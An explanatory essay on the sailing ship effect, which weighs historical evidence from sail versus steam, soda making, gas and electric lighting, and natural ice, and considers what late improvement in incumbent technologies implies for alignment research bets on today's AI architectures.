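# The sailing ship effect and alignment research: do old technologies improve when threatened, and what should researchers bet on?

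## What the sailing ship effect is and why it matters for alignment research

The sailing ship effect is the claim that an established technology improves faster once a new technology threatens to replace it. The established technology, or a firm that makes it, is called the incumbent, and the new technology is called the challenger. The name comes from the nineteenth century, when sailing ships improved markedly while steamships were taking over their trade. Some writers call the pattern a "last gasp" and have reported it in products including gas lamps, bicycle frames and computer processors. The effect also bears on how much effort researchers should put into making today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe if a different kind of system may replace them.

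The American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan described the pattern in his book *Inventing the Ship* (1935). He wrote of the sailing ship's "apotheosis during her decline and just before extermination", and thought it "partly vouchsafed by her supplanter, the steamer". To vouchsafe is to grant, so Gilfillan's wording leaves the mechanism open. Steamers might have alarmed the builders of sailing ships into working harder, or supplied something the builders could use. W. H. Ward named the effect in 1967, in an article for a physicists' bulletin, and made the bolder claim that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship arrived than in the three hundred years before. That comparison does not by itself show that steam caused the difference. Scholars still dispute whether the effect occurred in sailing ships at all. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found no trace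 of it there, while De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, credit competition with steam for large advances in sail.

Later definitions are narrower than Gilfillan's, though they don't all agree. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, use the name only when firms intentionally improve the old technology because of the new one. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, also requires a deliberate acceleration of innovation. But *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), a study of competing car powertrains, treats "try harder" and "spillovers" as two versions of one effect. That wider definition includes cases where makers of the old technology borrow a good part from a rival product, even if nobody felt threatened. Using one name for the claim about threat and another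 for borrowing is clearer.

### The S-curve

Late improvement is surprising because a technology's performance, plotted against the effort put into it, often follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while engineers learn what works, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a limit set by physics or its basic design.

Filatrella and De Liso, a physicist and an economist, put the upper part of this curve into an equation:

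P(t+1) = P(t) + R(t) × γ × exp(−M / (M − P(t)))

Here P is performance, R is spending on research and development, γ is how efficiently spending improves performance, and M is the highest performance the technology can reach. The exponential term is about 0.37 when performance is far below the limit, about 0.14 at half the limit, and less than 0.01 at four fifths of the limit. At that point, the same budget produces roughly a fiftieth of the improvement it produced at the start.

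Extra money should therefore only slightly improve an incumbent technology that is close to its limit. If its performance surges anyway, it may have been further from the limit than people believed, something may have raised the limit, or the performance figures may be misleading.

### Four explanations of late improvement

**Deliberate acceleration**, the sailing ship effect in the strict sense, occurs when makers of the incumbent technology see the threat and work harder to improve it. Filatrella and De Liso show why a profit-seeking firm might do so. In the simplest version of their model, the incumbent's market share is its performance divided by the sum of both technologies' performances, P_A / (P_A + P_B). A small improvement in the incumbent therefore raises its share at a rate of P_B / (P_A + P_B)². This rate is zero when there is no challenger and, for a given level of incumbent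 performance, highest when the challenger performs equally well, so the incentive to spend is strongest in a close race. In their illustration, the challenger still overtakes the incumbent because its limit is higher, but later and at a higher level of performance than it would have without the incumbent's response.

Filatrella and De Liso's model is limited as evidence because it assumes that a firm without a rival spends nothing on research. The incumbent therefore does not improve until the challenger appears, and every later gain counts as a response to it. Real industries usually contain several makers of the same technology, who compete with one another and improve their products even without an outside threat. The model shows that the incentive is coherent, but not how often it has mattered.

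**Spillover** means that parts or knowledge developed for the challenger improve the incumbent. A borrowed material might raise the limit M in the equation, and a borrowed technique might raise the efficiency γ. This doesn't require fear of the challenger, since a maker may adopt a better component whoever invented it. Spillover can even produce a hybrid, which combines components of both technologies. In *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, Furr and Snow (2024) treat hybrids as a separate response, alongside extending the old technology and withdrawing to a niche.

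In this kind of withdrawal, called **retreat**, the incumbent gives up some uses and keeps those that suit it best. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, contrast it with "racing", which means trying to hold off the challenger by improving the old technology's performance. They point out that a challenger's arrival can reveal how much buyers differ in what they want, and that some buyers may still be best off with the old product. Retreat can then be a sensible choice rather than a sign of bad management.

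An old technology's average performance also rises when a newer one displaces it from the uses where it performs worst, even if the old technology itself hasn't improved. Suppose that an old type of motor drives 100 lifts at 50 per cent efficiency, 100 looms at 60 per cent and 100 pumps at 70 per cent. If a new type replaces it first in the lifts and later in the looms, the old type's average efficiency rises from 60 to 65 and then to 70 per cent.

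| Uses that remain | Average efficiency, motors unchanged | Average efficiency if every remaining motor gets 2 points worse after the challenger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts, looms, pumps (before the challenger) | 60 | 60 |
| Looms, pumps | 65 | 63 |
| Pumps | 70 | 68 |

The average rises by ten points even though nobody has improved a motor, and it would still rise by eight if the motors got worse. The rise begins when the challenger arrives and is steepest when the challenger spreads fastest, as we would expect if engineers were improving the motors in response to the threat.

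The management scholar Rita McGrath describes how the results of large integrated steel mills improved when small "mini-mills" took the cheap end of the market, because the steel the large mills still sold carried higher margins. The industry then went through a severe restructuring. McGrath was summarising research by Daniel Snow, who attributed "last gasps", the late improvements in old technologies, to retreat and spillover rather than to urgent investment, the usual explanation. She notes that retreat can also bring some real progress, since a firm with fewer markets can concentrate on them and learn more.

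The simplest explanation is **an existing trend**, in which the incumbent was already improving and continued to do so. *Path dependence & path creation* (Pearson, 2016) quotes a 1976 study by Cooper and Schendel of 22 firms in seven industries. In every industry "the old technology continued to be improved", and it reached its highest stage after the new one had appeared. This isn't strong evidence for the sailing ship effect, because any technology that is still improving when a challenger arrives will reach its peak afterwards. Howells argues that histories of technological replacement are easily misread as showing the effect, and that it is probably rare if it occurs at all.

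### Evidence that separates the explanations

These explanations can operate together, and often the most that a historian can do is estimate their shares. They do, however, leave different traces.

| Explanation | Performance within a single use | When improvement quickens | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate acceleration | Rises faster than before | After makers recognise the threat | The incumbent's own research, with records that mention the challenger |
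| Spillover | Rises, often in a step | After the challenger's parts or methods become available | The challenger's developers or suppliers |
| Retreat | Can stay flat | As buyers in each use switch | None needed |
| Existing trend | Rises at the earlier rate | No change of pace | The incumbent's own makers, for other reasons |

Timing is the easiest of these to check. If the incumbent's improvement sped up before the challenger could do the same job, the threat is unlikely to be the cause, unless makers saw it coming. Damásio and Mendonça (2018), in *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics*, tested whether yearly growth in the average size of British sailing ships helped predict the next year's growth for steamships, and vice versa, after allowing for each type's own past growth and the state of the economy. They repeated the test for the years up to 1914 in *Leader-follower dynamics in real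 historical time* (2022), and the results varied with the period and the statistical method. Such a test can show that growth in one type helps predict growth in the other, but not that one causes the other. Average size also has the same problem as the motors, because if steamers displace small sailing ships first, the average sailing ship becomes bigger without any change in shipbuilding.

A harder requirement is estimating the counterfactual, or how the incumbent would have fared without the challenger. The sailing ship effect is the gap between that estimate and what happened. Analysts can make the estimate by extending the earlier trend or by comparing threatened firms with similar firms that faced no challenger. Extending a trend is unreliable when progress follows an S-curve. A straight line drawn from the slow early years makes the ordinary steep middle of the curve look like a response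 to the challenger. An analyst who expected the curve to flatten will mistake steady progress for acceleration. Comparing firms avoids this problem if the threatened firms were similar to the others to begin with.

Neither method reveals intention, which the strict definition requires. To establish intention, historians need budgets, letters or patents that show what engineers were trying to do and why.

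### Alignment research and the systems it studies

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to find out when they don't. A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, adjusts these values until the system scores well on some task. Alignment is difficult because a system can score well for reasons its developers neither wanted nor noticed. Researchers therefore test how systems behave, alter their training, and try to interpret the calculations inside them.

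Most of this work concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. "Replacing" one can mean several things, and what researchers would lose depends on the kind of replacement.

A change of architecture alters how a network's computations are arranged. The dominant architecture is the transformer, which uses an operation called attention to relate each piece of a text directly to the pieces before it. An alternative might instead carry forward a compact running summary of the text, and developers could still train it on the same text to do the same task. A tool for examining attention would not work on this network, but a test that only compares questions with answers would work as before.

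Developers can change the training method without changing the architecture. For example, they might first train a transformer to predict the next word of human writing, and then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and gets a higher score when it succeeds. The system may learn quite different behavior in each stage, and may also fail in different ways.

A change of paradigm is wider, because the paradigm is the whole way of building AI, including architecture, training method and source of data. A system that learned continually from its own experience, with little human text, would probably count as a new paradigm even if it contained a transformer, though the boundary is a matter of judgement. Economists use the word in a related sense. *Technological Paradigms, Sailing-Ship Effect, Presumptive Anomaly* (De Liso, 2026) applies it to the structural knowledge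 and concrete components of a technology. The paper also discusses the "presumptive anomaly", in which people look for an alternative to a technology that works perfectly well and could still improve, so challengers can appear long before an incumbent fails.

A research bet is a decision to spend limited time and money on work whose value depends on how AI develops. Some researchers bet on prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods broadly like today's, while others prepare for different methods. The choice depends partly on transfer, meaning how much of a result's value remains after another system replaces the one researchers used to develop it.

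Suppose a result is worth V if current systems are still in use when it matters, and keeps a fraction T of that value if they have been replaced. If the probability of replacement by then is p, the expected value is V × (1 − p × (1 − T)). With p at 0.5 and T at 0.2, the expected value is 0.6V. Reducing p to 0.25 raises it to 0.8V, and raising T to 0.8 instead raises it to 0.9V.

Industrial history bears on both quantities. Late improvement may postpone replacement, which affects p. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* reports a temporary delay of this kind among carburettor makers, and Pearson warns that forecasts which ignore the incumbent's response can overestimate how quickly a new technology will spread. The cause of the improvement matters because a forecaster who extends past trends has already allowed for steady progress, but not for deliberate acceleration or spillover. Retreat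 is less reassuring, because if the most capable AI systems moved to a new design and transformers survived only in cheap, routine uses, alignment methods for transformers would keep working mainly where less depended on them.

Borrowing between rivals matters for T because it may let old knowledge carry over. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, suggest that firms can learn a new technology by first building hybrids. If a new AI architecture kept some of the transformer's components, methods for studying those components might also remain useful. But the industrial evidence mostly concerns whether firms survived, and a firm can survive because its engineers learn quickly, even if their old designs become worthless. Transfer concerns the designs as well as the engineers, so this evidence is only indirect support for the claim that research results would carry over.

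## Sail against steam, 1814 to 1914

Sailing ships and steamships competed for about a century. Steamers took over the short crossings first and reached the longest ocean routes decades later. In 1865, they were serious rivals to sailing ships carrying emigrants across the Atlantic but hardly competed with those bound for Australia. Researchers can use these differences to test whether the threat from steam made sailing ships better. If it did, sailing ships should have improved most where and when steamers were about to replace them.

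### Coal and the length of the voyage

A steamship had to carry its own coal, which took up room that could have held passengers or cargo. On early steamers it halved the available space, according to *Emigrant voyages from the UK to North America and Australasia, 1853–1913* (Hatton, 2024). Even with better engines, a steamer burning 30 tons of coal a day used 1,500 tons on a 50-day voyage to Australia. That coal cost about £1,875, equal to around 130 adult fares.

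The economic historian Knick Harley attributed the slow spread of steam to this problem. The longer the voyage, the larger the share of a ship's capacity that its owner had to give up to fuel, and for most of the period coaling stations helped only slightly. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) quotes Harley and finds the same pattern in newspaper records of ships reaching Barcelona. Among arrivals from European ports in 1860, almost all the steamers had come about 500 kilometres, and sailing ships made most of the longer journeys. By 1880 steamers commonly came from ports 2,000 to 4,000 kilometres away.

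Engineers had meanwhile raised boiler pressures and introduced compound engines, which got more work from each ton of coal by using the same steam in one cylinder after another. According to *The Collier Problem* (Woods, 2024), steamers cost less to run than sailing ships on voyages of up to 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 and up to 8,600 in 1890.

Passenger figures show how far apart the routes were. Steamers brought 1 per cent of the passengers who reached New York in 1852, 45 per cent in 1864 and 97 per cent in 1873. They brought only 0.4 per cent of those who reached Queensland in the 1870s, and then 75 per cent in the 1880s. Hatton (2025), in *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam*, puts the delay down to business as well as engineering:

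- Ships had no coaling station on the 5,000 or so nautical miles between the Cape of Good Hope and Australia.
- The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the voyage to India by about 4,000 nautical miles but the voyage to Melbourne or Sydney by only about 500, and steamers paid heavy tolls to use it.
- Return cargoes were scarce outside the wool season until refrigeration opened an export trade in meat and dairy produce around 1880.

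Between 1852 and 1875, 24 shipping lines planned or started steam services to Australia, and 17 of them ran for less than five years.

Sailing ships therefore lasted on this route largely because steam was not ready. *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85* (Hatton, 2024) quotes the historian Gerald Graham, who gave some of the credit to better construction but thought the long delay in developing an effective high-pressure engine mattered more. An old technology can survive for a long time without improving any faster than before.

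Steamers depended on sailing ships for their fuel. A sailing ship burned no coal on the way to a distant coaling station, so it could deliver a full load. Woods found that about a quarter of the sailing ships with a listed cargo in Lloyd's casualty returns for 1900–1904 were carrying coal. Ships in casualty returns may not be typical of the whole fleet, but the trade was clearly large. This complicates the idea that steam threatened sail, because an owner might have ordered a big new sailing ship to supply steamers rather than to compete with them.

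Many ships also combined sail and steam. Ocean-going steamers carried a full set of sails until the 1890s, and their captains could stop the engines in a good wind. The most successful early steamer on the Australian route, the *Great Britain*, made 32 voyages to Australia between 1852 and 1875 and carried nearly 16,000 passengers. It became more of a sailing ship with each refit, a change Hatton describes as one from a steamship with sails to a sailing ship with an engine. In this case a steamer gained features of a sailing ship, which is the opposite of what the sailing ship effect would lead us to look for.

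### Dating the threat

Mendonça argues against the effect mainly from timing. He combined quantitative evidence with a systematic review of maritime history and concluded that the merchant sailing ship became modern before steamers could compete with it effectively. If he is right, this is evidence against steam as the cause of that modernization.

De Liso and colleagues answered with a new statistical analysis, which confirmed the effect. They describe a battle between sail and steam that lasted about sixty years, which may explain part of the disagreement. A battle that long must have begun well before steamers could carry emigrants to Australia, and probably before they could carry them to New York. An improvement made in 1850 came during the battle if any working steamship counts as a threat, but before it if a threat means a steamer that could do the same job at a competitive price.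 The second definition is better for testing whether fear of replacement drove the improvement, although an alert builder might have worried earlier.

Other evidence supports Mendonça's claim that sailing ships were improving well before ocean steamers existed. Steamers first crossed the Atlantic from east to west in 1838. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite earlier research on naval logbooks, in which median speeds under sail rose from about 4 knots around 1780 to 5 in the early 1800s and 6 by the late 1820s. East India Company ships took 154 days to reach Asia in the 1770s and 130 in the 1820s. One reason was copper sheathing, which kept weed and barnacles off wooden hulls. Losses on ocean routes also halved between the 1780s and the 1820s, according to Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar.

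These figures come from warships and East Indiamen, so they don't show when ordinary merchant ships became modern. But they weaken W. H. Ward's claim that progress in sailing ships was exceptional in the fifty years after the steamship arrived. Progress was already quick when those fifty years began, and some of it would have continued without steam.

### What average tonnage can show

Damásio and Mendonça calculated the annual growth rate of the average net tonnage of British sailing ships, and separately of steamers, for 1814–1865 and 1865–1914. Net tonnage measures the space inside a ship that can earn money. Larger hulls carry goods more cheaply, so average size is a reasonable stand-in for useful technical progress, though it captures only one kind.

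Their first method tests for Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Despite the name, this is a test of prediction: one series "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's next value, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. For sailing ships the equation is:

sail growth this year = constant + a × (sail growth last year) + b × (steam growth last year) + c × (economic growth last year) + error

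If b is zero, last year's change in steamships doesn't help predict this year's change in sailing ships. A matching equation predicts the growth of steamships.

The test found no link between sail and steam in either direction in either period. For 1865–1914, the p-values for the two directions were 0.47 and 0.61. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if no relationship exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

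For 1865–1914, the estimate of b was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a plausible range of roughly −0.25 to 0.15. If steamships had grown ten percentage points faster in one year, the growth of sailing ships in the next year would have changed by between roughly −2.5 and +1.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with a small response but not a large one, provided that the response was proportional and came within a year.

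Damásio and Mendonça suspected that the relationship was not proportional, so they also used a model based on Markov chains, in which the probability of each state next year depends only on the state this year. They sorted the years into five equal groups for each type of ship and for the economy, from very slow growth to very fast. They could then count how often a very fast year for steam came before a slow, middling or fast year for sail, and turn the counts into a table of probabilities. Two more tables link sail's growth to its own past and to the economy. The model weights each table by how much it helps to predict sail's next state.

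The model uses separate tables because a full Markov chain would have to distinguish 125 combinations of past states, far too many for about fifty years of data.

| Period | What predicts what | Weight | Standard error | Weight ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1814–1865 | Sail's past predicts steam | 10.28 | 4.71 | 2.2 |
| 1814–1865 | Steam's past predicts sail | 7.94 | 4.98 | 1.6 |
| 1865–1914 | Sail's past predicts steam | 7.07 | 4.03 | 1.8 |
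| 1865–1914 | Steam's past predicts sail | 5.47 | 1.96 | 2.8 |

A weight about twice its standard error is usually considered statistically significant. By that rule, sail led steam in the first period and steam led sail in the second. Damásio and Mendonça suggest that the new technology gained from coexisting with a lively old one in the early years. They describe the sailing ship in the later years as "on the defensive, reacting to steam". That is close to the effect Mendonça rejected in 2013, and it fits his earlier argument only if the important modernisation was over by 1865.

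The evidence for this change of leadership is thin. In each period, the weight that failed the test was large, but its estimate was too uncertain to pass. In the second period, it was larger than the weight that passed. The figures are compatible with influence in both directions throughout the century.

They are also compatible with much less influence than they seem to show. Each table has 25 cells, estimated from about fifty yearly observations, or roughly two per cell. The same years are then used to test the table's predictions. With so little data, a table will tend to "predict" those years even if the two series are unrelated. A stronger test would estimate the tables on some years and test them on others, though fifty years is not much data to split.

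A positive weight also doesn't show whether years of fast growth for steam usually came before years of fast or slow growth for sail. The weight would be positive in either case, but only fast growth for sail would support the sailing ship effect.

Even if growth in steamships did come before faster growth in sailing ships, a response to a threat is not the most natural explanation for a link from one year to the next. A deliberate response would probably take several years to show, because owners had to decide on a new ship, builders had to build it, and a fleet's average includes many vessels launched years earlier.

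New materials are a simpler explanation. Damásio and Mendonça note that new hull materials and framing methods made both kinds of ship larger. By the 1850s the standard ocean steamer had an iron hull and a screw propeller, but iron hulls became common on long-distance sailing ships only in the 1870s. If steamship builders adopted a material first and sailing-ship builders followed, growth in steamships would predict later growth in sailing ships. The link would reflect spillover if experience with steamers made iron practical for sailing ships, or a common cause if both groups drew on progress in the iron industry.

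Retreat could produce the same pattern, since steamers left sailing ships mainly with long bulk trades, which suited large hulls.

Size and speed did not always rise together, either. The average sailing ship reaching Barcelona grew from 47 tons in 1825 to 175 in 1915, yet Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that sailing speeds there hardly changed. Whether sailing ships seem to have improved under pressure therefore depends on whether we measure tonnage or speed.

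### Voyage times

Voyage times allow a comparison between a route that steam was taking over and one where it had made little progress. From Liverpool to New York, the fastest American sailing packets, which ran regular services, averaged 37.9 days in 1818–1832, 34.3 in 1833–1847 and 34.6 in 1848–1857. The ships kept getting bigger after 1830 but did not get faster.

*Time on the Crossing* (Hatton, 2023) follows ordinary emigrant ships on the same route through the years when steamers replaced them. Hatton matched departure dates in official reports with New York passenger lists and found arrival dates for 2,399 of 2,832 voyages between 1853 and 1869.

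| Year | Voyages by sail | Average days by sail | Voyages by steam | Average days by steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | 132 | 38.5 | 1 | 19.0 |
| 1860 | 92 | 36.8 | 41 | 15.4 |
| 1864 | 64 | 37.5 | 87 | 15.3 |
| 1869 | 16 | 41.2 | 197 | 14.0 |

Sailing ships on this route lost almost all the emigrant trade in little more than a decade without becoming any faster. Barcelona's records also suggest that competition from steam did not make sailing ships faster, since most of the port's traffic came over fairly short distances, where steamers competed early. The Barcelona speeds are approximate, because Galofré-Vilà and colleagues knew how long each voyage took but had to estimate its route.

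The voyage to Australia shortened much more. Emigrant ships took about 125 days to reach Sydney in 1837–1841, 101 in 1857–1861 and 87 in 1877–1881, almost entirely under sail. The larger improvement came on the route where steam was the weaker rival, the opposite of what we would expect if sailing ships improved simply because steam threatened them.

The dates give little support to the argument that losing the Atlantic to steam may have made builders work harder on sailing ships for the routes they still held. Sydney voyages became 24 days shorter in the twenty years before about 1860, but only 14 days shorter in the twenty years after, when steam was completing its takeover of the Atlantic emigrant trade. Later reductions may have been harder to achieve, as an S-curve would suggest, so the slowdown does not rule out a response to steam. But a defender of the sailing ship effect has to argue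 that progress would otherwise have slowed even more.

The Atlantic figures have a weakness too. Gold discoveries in Australia in 1851 drew some of the faster ships away from other routes, so those left on the Atlantic may have been slower than the fleet as a whole. They also sailed west against the prevailing wind, which better design could only partly overcome. The lack of progress on that route therefore doesn't prove that nobody was trying to improve sailing ships.

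Hatton examined more closely why voyages to Australia became shorter, using 311 direct voyages from Britain to Adelaide between 1848 and 1885. Passage times fell by about three weeks. The most important ship feature was the clipper shape, a long, narrow hull with a sharp bow. He had no exact record of hull shapes, so he counted a ship as a clipper if it was at least five times as long as it was wide. These ships arrived about seven days sooner than others of the same size, age, rig and material sailing in the same season. When he adjusted only for season, voyages shortened by about half a day per year, but this trend almost disappeared once he also accounted for the ships' features.

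Better navigation also contributed. Captains learned to sail far to the south, where the route around the globe was shorter and the westerly winds were stronger. On voyages to Melbourne in 1854–1862, each extra degree south at one point in the Indian Ocean was associated with about 1.4 fewer days on the eastward leg. The benefit ended at around 50 degrees south, where captains also faced icebergs and storms. Clippers and larger ships could make better use of this route, so the gain from navigation came partly from the new ships.

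Several pressures that had little to do with steam encouraged builders to adopt the new designs. The gold rushes in California and Australia made speed valuable. An older British tonnage rule had based port dues on length and breadth alone, which encouraged deep, clumsy hulls. A fairer rule took full legal force in 1855. British builders also lost some protection from foreign competition in 1849. Any of these changes could have led to faster sailing ships in the 1850s, and they fit the timing better than competition from steamships, which didn't carry most emigrants to Australia until thirty years later.

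Steam's most plausible contribution to sailing ships was the iron hull. Iron hulls were stiffer than wooden ones, so builders could make them larger. In Hatton's figures, iron ships reached Adelaide about four and a half days sooner than wooden ones of similar size, age and rig. The advantage fell to about three days and was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the clipper shape. Sailing-ship builders may well have learned from iron steamers, but stronger hulls would have been worth having even without competition from steam.

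## Soda, gas light and natural ice

Writers on innovation often cite cases from other industries as evidence for the sailing ship effect. Pearson traces three of these cases to two books. In 1985 Rothwell and Zegveld claimed the effect for the nineteenth-century alkali industry, which made soda. Utterback later claimed it for American gas lighting and for the trade in ice cut from frozen lakes. The old technology eventually lost in all three industries, but the cases differ considerably in how much it improved first and whether the rival was the reason.

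### Soda

Soda, or sodium carbonate, was a raw material for glass, soap and textiles. Nicolas Leblanc worked out how to make it from common salt around 1789, according to EBSCO's *Leblanc Develops Soda Production*. Makers treated the salt with sulphuric acid, then heated the product with coal and limestone:

2 NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2 HCl

Na₂SO₄ + 2 C + CaCO₃ → Na₂CO₃ + CaS + 2 CO₂

The equations show why the process was so dirty. Each ton of soda leaves about 0.7 tons of hydrochloric acid (HCl) and about the same weight of calcium sulphide (CaS), which contains all the sulphur the maker had paid for. Makers let the sulphide pile up and sent the acid up tall chimneys or into rivers. The acid destroyed vegetation and killed fish, and lawsuits followed, as the Science History Institute's *Making the Process* recounts.

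In the 1860s the Belgian Ernest Solvay began making soda from salt, ammonia and carbon dioxide. The reaction was already known, but earlier attempts had failed commercially because ammonia was too expensive to waste. Solvay recovered it with lime and reused it, so his process consumed mainly salt, limestone and fuel. His costs were lower than the Leblanc makers'.

Caveman Chemistry's *Chapter 24. Solvay (Ammonia)* describes two large improvements to the Leblanc process after Solvay had started. In 1868 Deacon found a way to turn the waste acid into chlorine for bleaching powder, and in 1887 Chance found a way to recover sulphur from the waste heaps. By the equations above, these let a maker use at most 0.7 tons of acid and 0.3 tons of sulphur for every ton of soda. They made the waste worth something but did not increase the amount of soda produced from a ton of salt.

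The date of Deacon's process fits the sailing ship effect poorly. Solvay had opened his first works only three years earlier, and nobody in Britain, where Deacon worked, was yet making soda by Solvay's method. A law of 1863 obliged British soda makers to capture nearly all their acid, which gave them a more immediate reason to look for a use for it. Chance's process is a better candidate, since Solvay's soda was underselling Leblanc's by 1887. But the sulphur in the waste heaps had been worth recovering for decades, so soda makers had a motive to recover it before Solvay became a rival, even if his competition made it more urgent.

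The Leblanc makers could also fall back on selling bleaching powder. Solvay's process left the chlorine from the salt in calcium chloride, which was nearly worthless, so he had no bleach to sell. A Leblanc works could therefore lose money on soda, earn it back on bleach, and look more profitable than its soda business was.

### Gas light

Gas lighting is a stronger case, because the improvement was large and contemporaries linked it to electricity. Older burners gave light from the flame itself. The Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach put a mantle over a hotter flame. The mantle was a cotton mesh soaked to contain 99 per cent thorium oxide and 1 per cent cerium oxide, which glow brightly when hot. Bright (1949), in *The Electric-Lamp Industry*, estimates that the mantle cut the cost of gas lighting by about two thirds. Pearson cites a British estimate that it used about a quarter as much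 gas for the same light.

Bright also reports a much larger improvement. Mantles burning gas at high pressure in the early 1900s gave 60 to 70 candlepower per cubic foot of gas per hour, 10 to 17 times the 4 to 6 from very early burners. But those burners were decades older than Edison's lamp. If the mantle alone accounted for a factor of four, other changes must have contributed a further factor of roughly 2.5 to 4, and some of those came before gas had an electric rival.

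Bright was certain that competition from electric light "made gas wake up". The dates are consistent with this. Edison's lamp went on sale around 1880, and Welsbach invented the mantle in 1883, which came into wide use in the early and middle 1890s. But inventors had been trying similar devices for much longer. Bright himself lists a platinum basket coated with lime from 1839 and an attempt with zirconia from 1867, both before anyone sold a practical electric lamp for the home.

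The threat explains the mantle's adoption better than its invention. Early mantles were fragile, and in Britain a patent monopoly kept them expensive. Some gas engineers didn't want them, because customers who needed less gas for the same light might buy less. By the early 1900s electric light was getting cheaper. In 1901 the British gas industry jointly fought the holder of the mantle patent in court and won, and mantles then spread widely. Pearson counts this as an early sailing ship effect. The industry was certainly responding deliberately to competition, but it did so by removing a legal obstacle to an invention that was already some years old. Whether that counts as a sailing ship effect depends on whether "improvement" means better technology or better lighting in people's homes.

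The later history of gas lighting doesn't fit a simple threat explanation either. Gas lighting gained inverted burners, artificial-silk mantles and higher pressures between 1897 and 1909, but according to Bright, it saw no major improvements after that. Pearson dates the point at which electric light became competitive with gas in Britain to around 1920, so if fear of electricity had been the main driver of progress, the decade before should have brought major improvements. More likely, gas lighting had come near the top of its S-curve, where extra effort produces little improvement.

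The gas companies still did well, so investors who bet on them fared much better than engineers who bet on gas lamps. Competition in the 1880s had already encouraged the companies to sell gas for heating, and the American industry's sales grew from 36.5 billion cubic feet in 1889 to 408 billion in 1929, while gas lighting almost disappeared.

### The electric lamp under threat

The mantle also alarmed the makers of electric lamps. Around 1893 some people doubted whether the electric lamp would survive, and Bright describes new efforts to improve it beginning in 1894. This reverses the sailing ship effect, because the newer technology was responding to a revival of the older one.

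Manufacturers suddenly faced more competition from one another as well as from gas, because the basic Edison patents in Britain and the United States expired at about the same time. Bright reports that work on better filaments (the glowing threads in the bulbs) had almost stopped in England while the patent monopoly lasted, which suggests that rivalry between lamp makers mattered a great deal. The immediate improvement also came partly at the expense of lamp life. Makers already knew that a lamp designed to burn out sooner could give more light for the same current, and after the mantle arrived they sold more lamps that lasted 800 hours, and then 600, instead of the standard 1,000. Most of the real rise in efficiency between 1880 and 1896, from 1.68 to about 3.5 lumens per watt, had come before 1885.

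A later episode gives better evidence of deliberate acceleration. In 1904 the inventor D. McFarlan Moore began selling long glass tubes in which an electric current made gas glow. His nitrogen tubes gave about 10 lumens per watt, more than the best filament lamps then on sale. General Electric, the largest American lamp maker, tried to buy his patents. Company executives also pressed the head of its laboratory to hire someone who could find a better filament, and in 1905 he hired William Coolidge. The resulting drawn-tungsten filament reached the market in 1911. Moore's long tubes lost their advantage, and General Electric bought his companies in 1912.

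This case has a named threat, a decision by managers who knew about it, and a technical result, which is more than the soda or gas cases offer. We still can't tell from it how much later tungsten filaments would have arrived without Moore's tube. Bright calls the tube an "extra inducement" to hasten work that was already under way, and European inventors were developing metal filaments too.

Some late improvements in lighting can be explained without a rival technology. In arc lamps, which made light from a current jumping between two carbon rods, American makers enclosed the arc in glass from about 1893. The rods then lasted about 150 hours instead of 10, though the lamp gave somewhat less light for its power. European makers did more with the "flaming" arc, which was far more efficient but at first needed new rods every ten hours or so. Bright attributes the difference to the high wages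 Americans paid the men who changed the rods and the higher price Europeans paid for electricity. Competition from gas and filament lamps may have encouraged both groups to improve the arc lamp, but it can't explain why they improved it in such different ways.

### Natural ice

The evidence is thinnest for ice. Pearson repeats Utterback's claim without saying how much natural ice harvesting improved once ice machines appeared. The trade's best-known advances came too early to be a response to those machines. New England merchants were cutting ice with horse-drawn tools and packing it in sawdust in the 1820s and 1830s, and these methods turned ice into a large business. Factories did not sell machine-made ice on any scale in the United States until after the Civil War.

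A later surge is possible, but showing one would require yearly figures for a single city, either the cost of a ton of delivered natural ice or the share that melted on the way. National averages would mislead, because factories had their greatest advantage in hot cities far from any frozen lake, and shipments to those cities lost the most ice to melting. As factories took over that trade, average losses on the remaining natural ice would have fallen even if nobody had changed how they cut, packed or shipped it.

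### Seven industries out of seven

Cooper and Schendel's 1976 study is more systematic than a collection of famous cases. All seven old technologies in it peaked after their rivals appeared. *Radical Innovation* (Utterback 1993) quotes their account of the usual sequence. The new technology comes from outside the industry, is crude and expensive at first, and spreads from one part of the market to the next. Sales of the old technology may keep growing for a few years, but the new one starts to outsell it 5 to 14 years after being introduced.

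Most of the threatened firms improved their old products and also invested heavily in the new technology, but they usually failed to build a lasting position in it. They kept investing in the old products even after sales had begun to fall quickly. Cooper and Schendel attribute this partly to office politics, since moving money to the new technology threatens the skills and influence of people who work on the old one. If so, spending on an old technology can stay high because the people in charge of it are protecting their positions, whatever its prospects for improvement.

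Utterback concludes that the old technology reaches its peak "only after it is mortally threatened". That may be true of the seven industries, but it is very weak evidence that the threat caused the peak. Suppose an old technology has a 30 per cent chance of setting a new performance record in any year, with or without a rival, and its makers keep working on it for ten years after the rival appears. The chance that it sets at least one record in those ten years, and so reaches its peak after the rival appears, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. The chance that this happens in all seven industries, if they are independent, is 82 per cent.

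Now suppose the rival doubles the yearly chance to 60 per cent. Seven out of seven goes from likely to almost certain. On these assumptions, Cooper and Schendel's result is only about 1.2 times as probable with a strong effect as with none. The pace of improvement before and after the challenger arrived would be much stronger evidence than the date of the peak.

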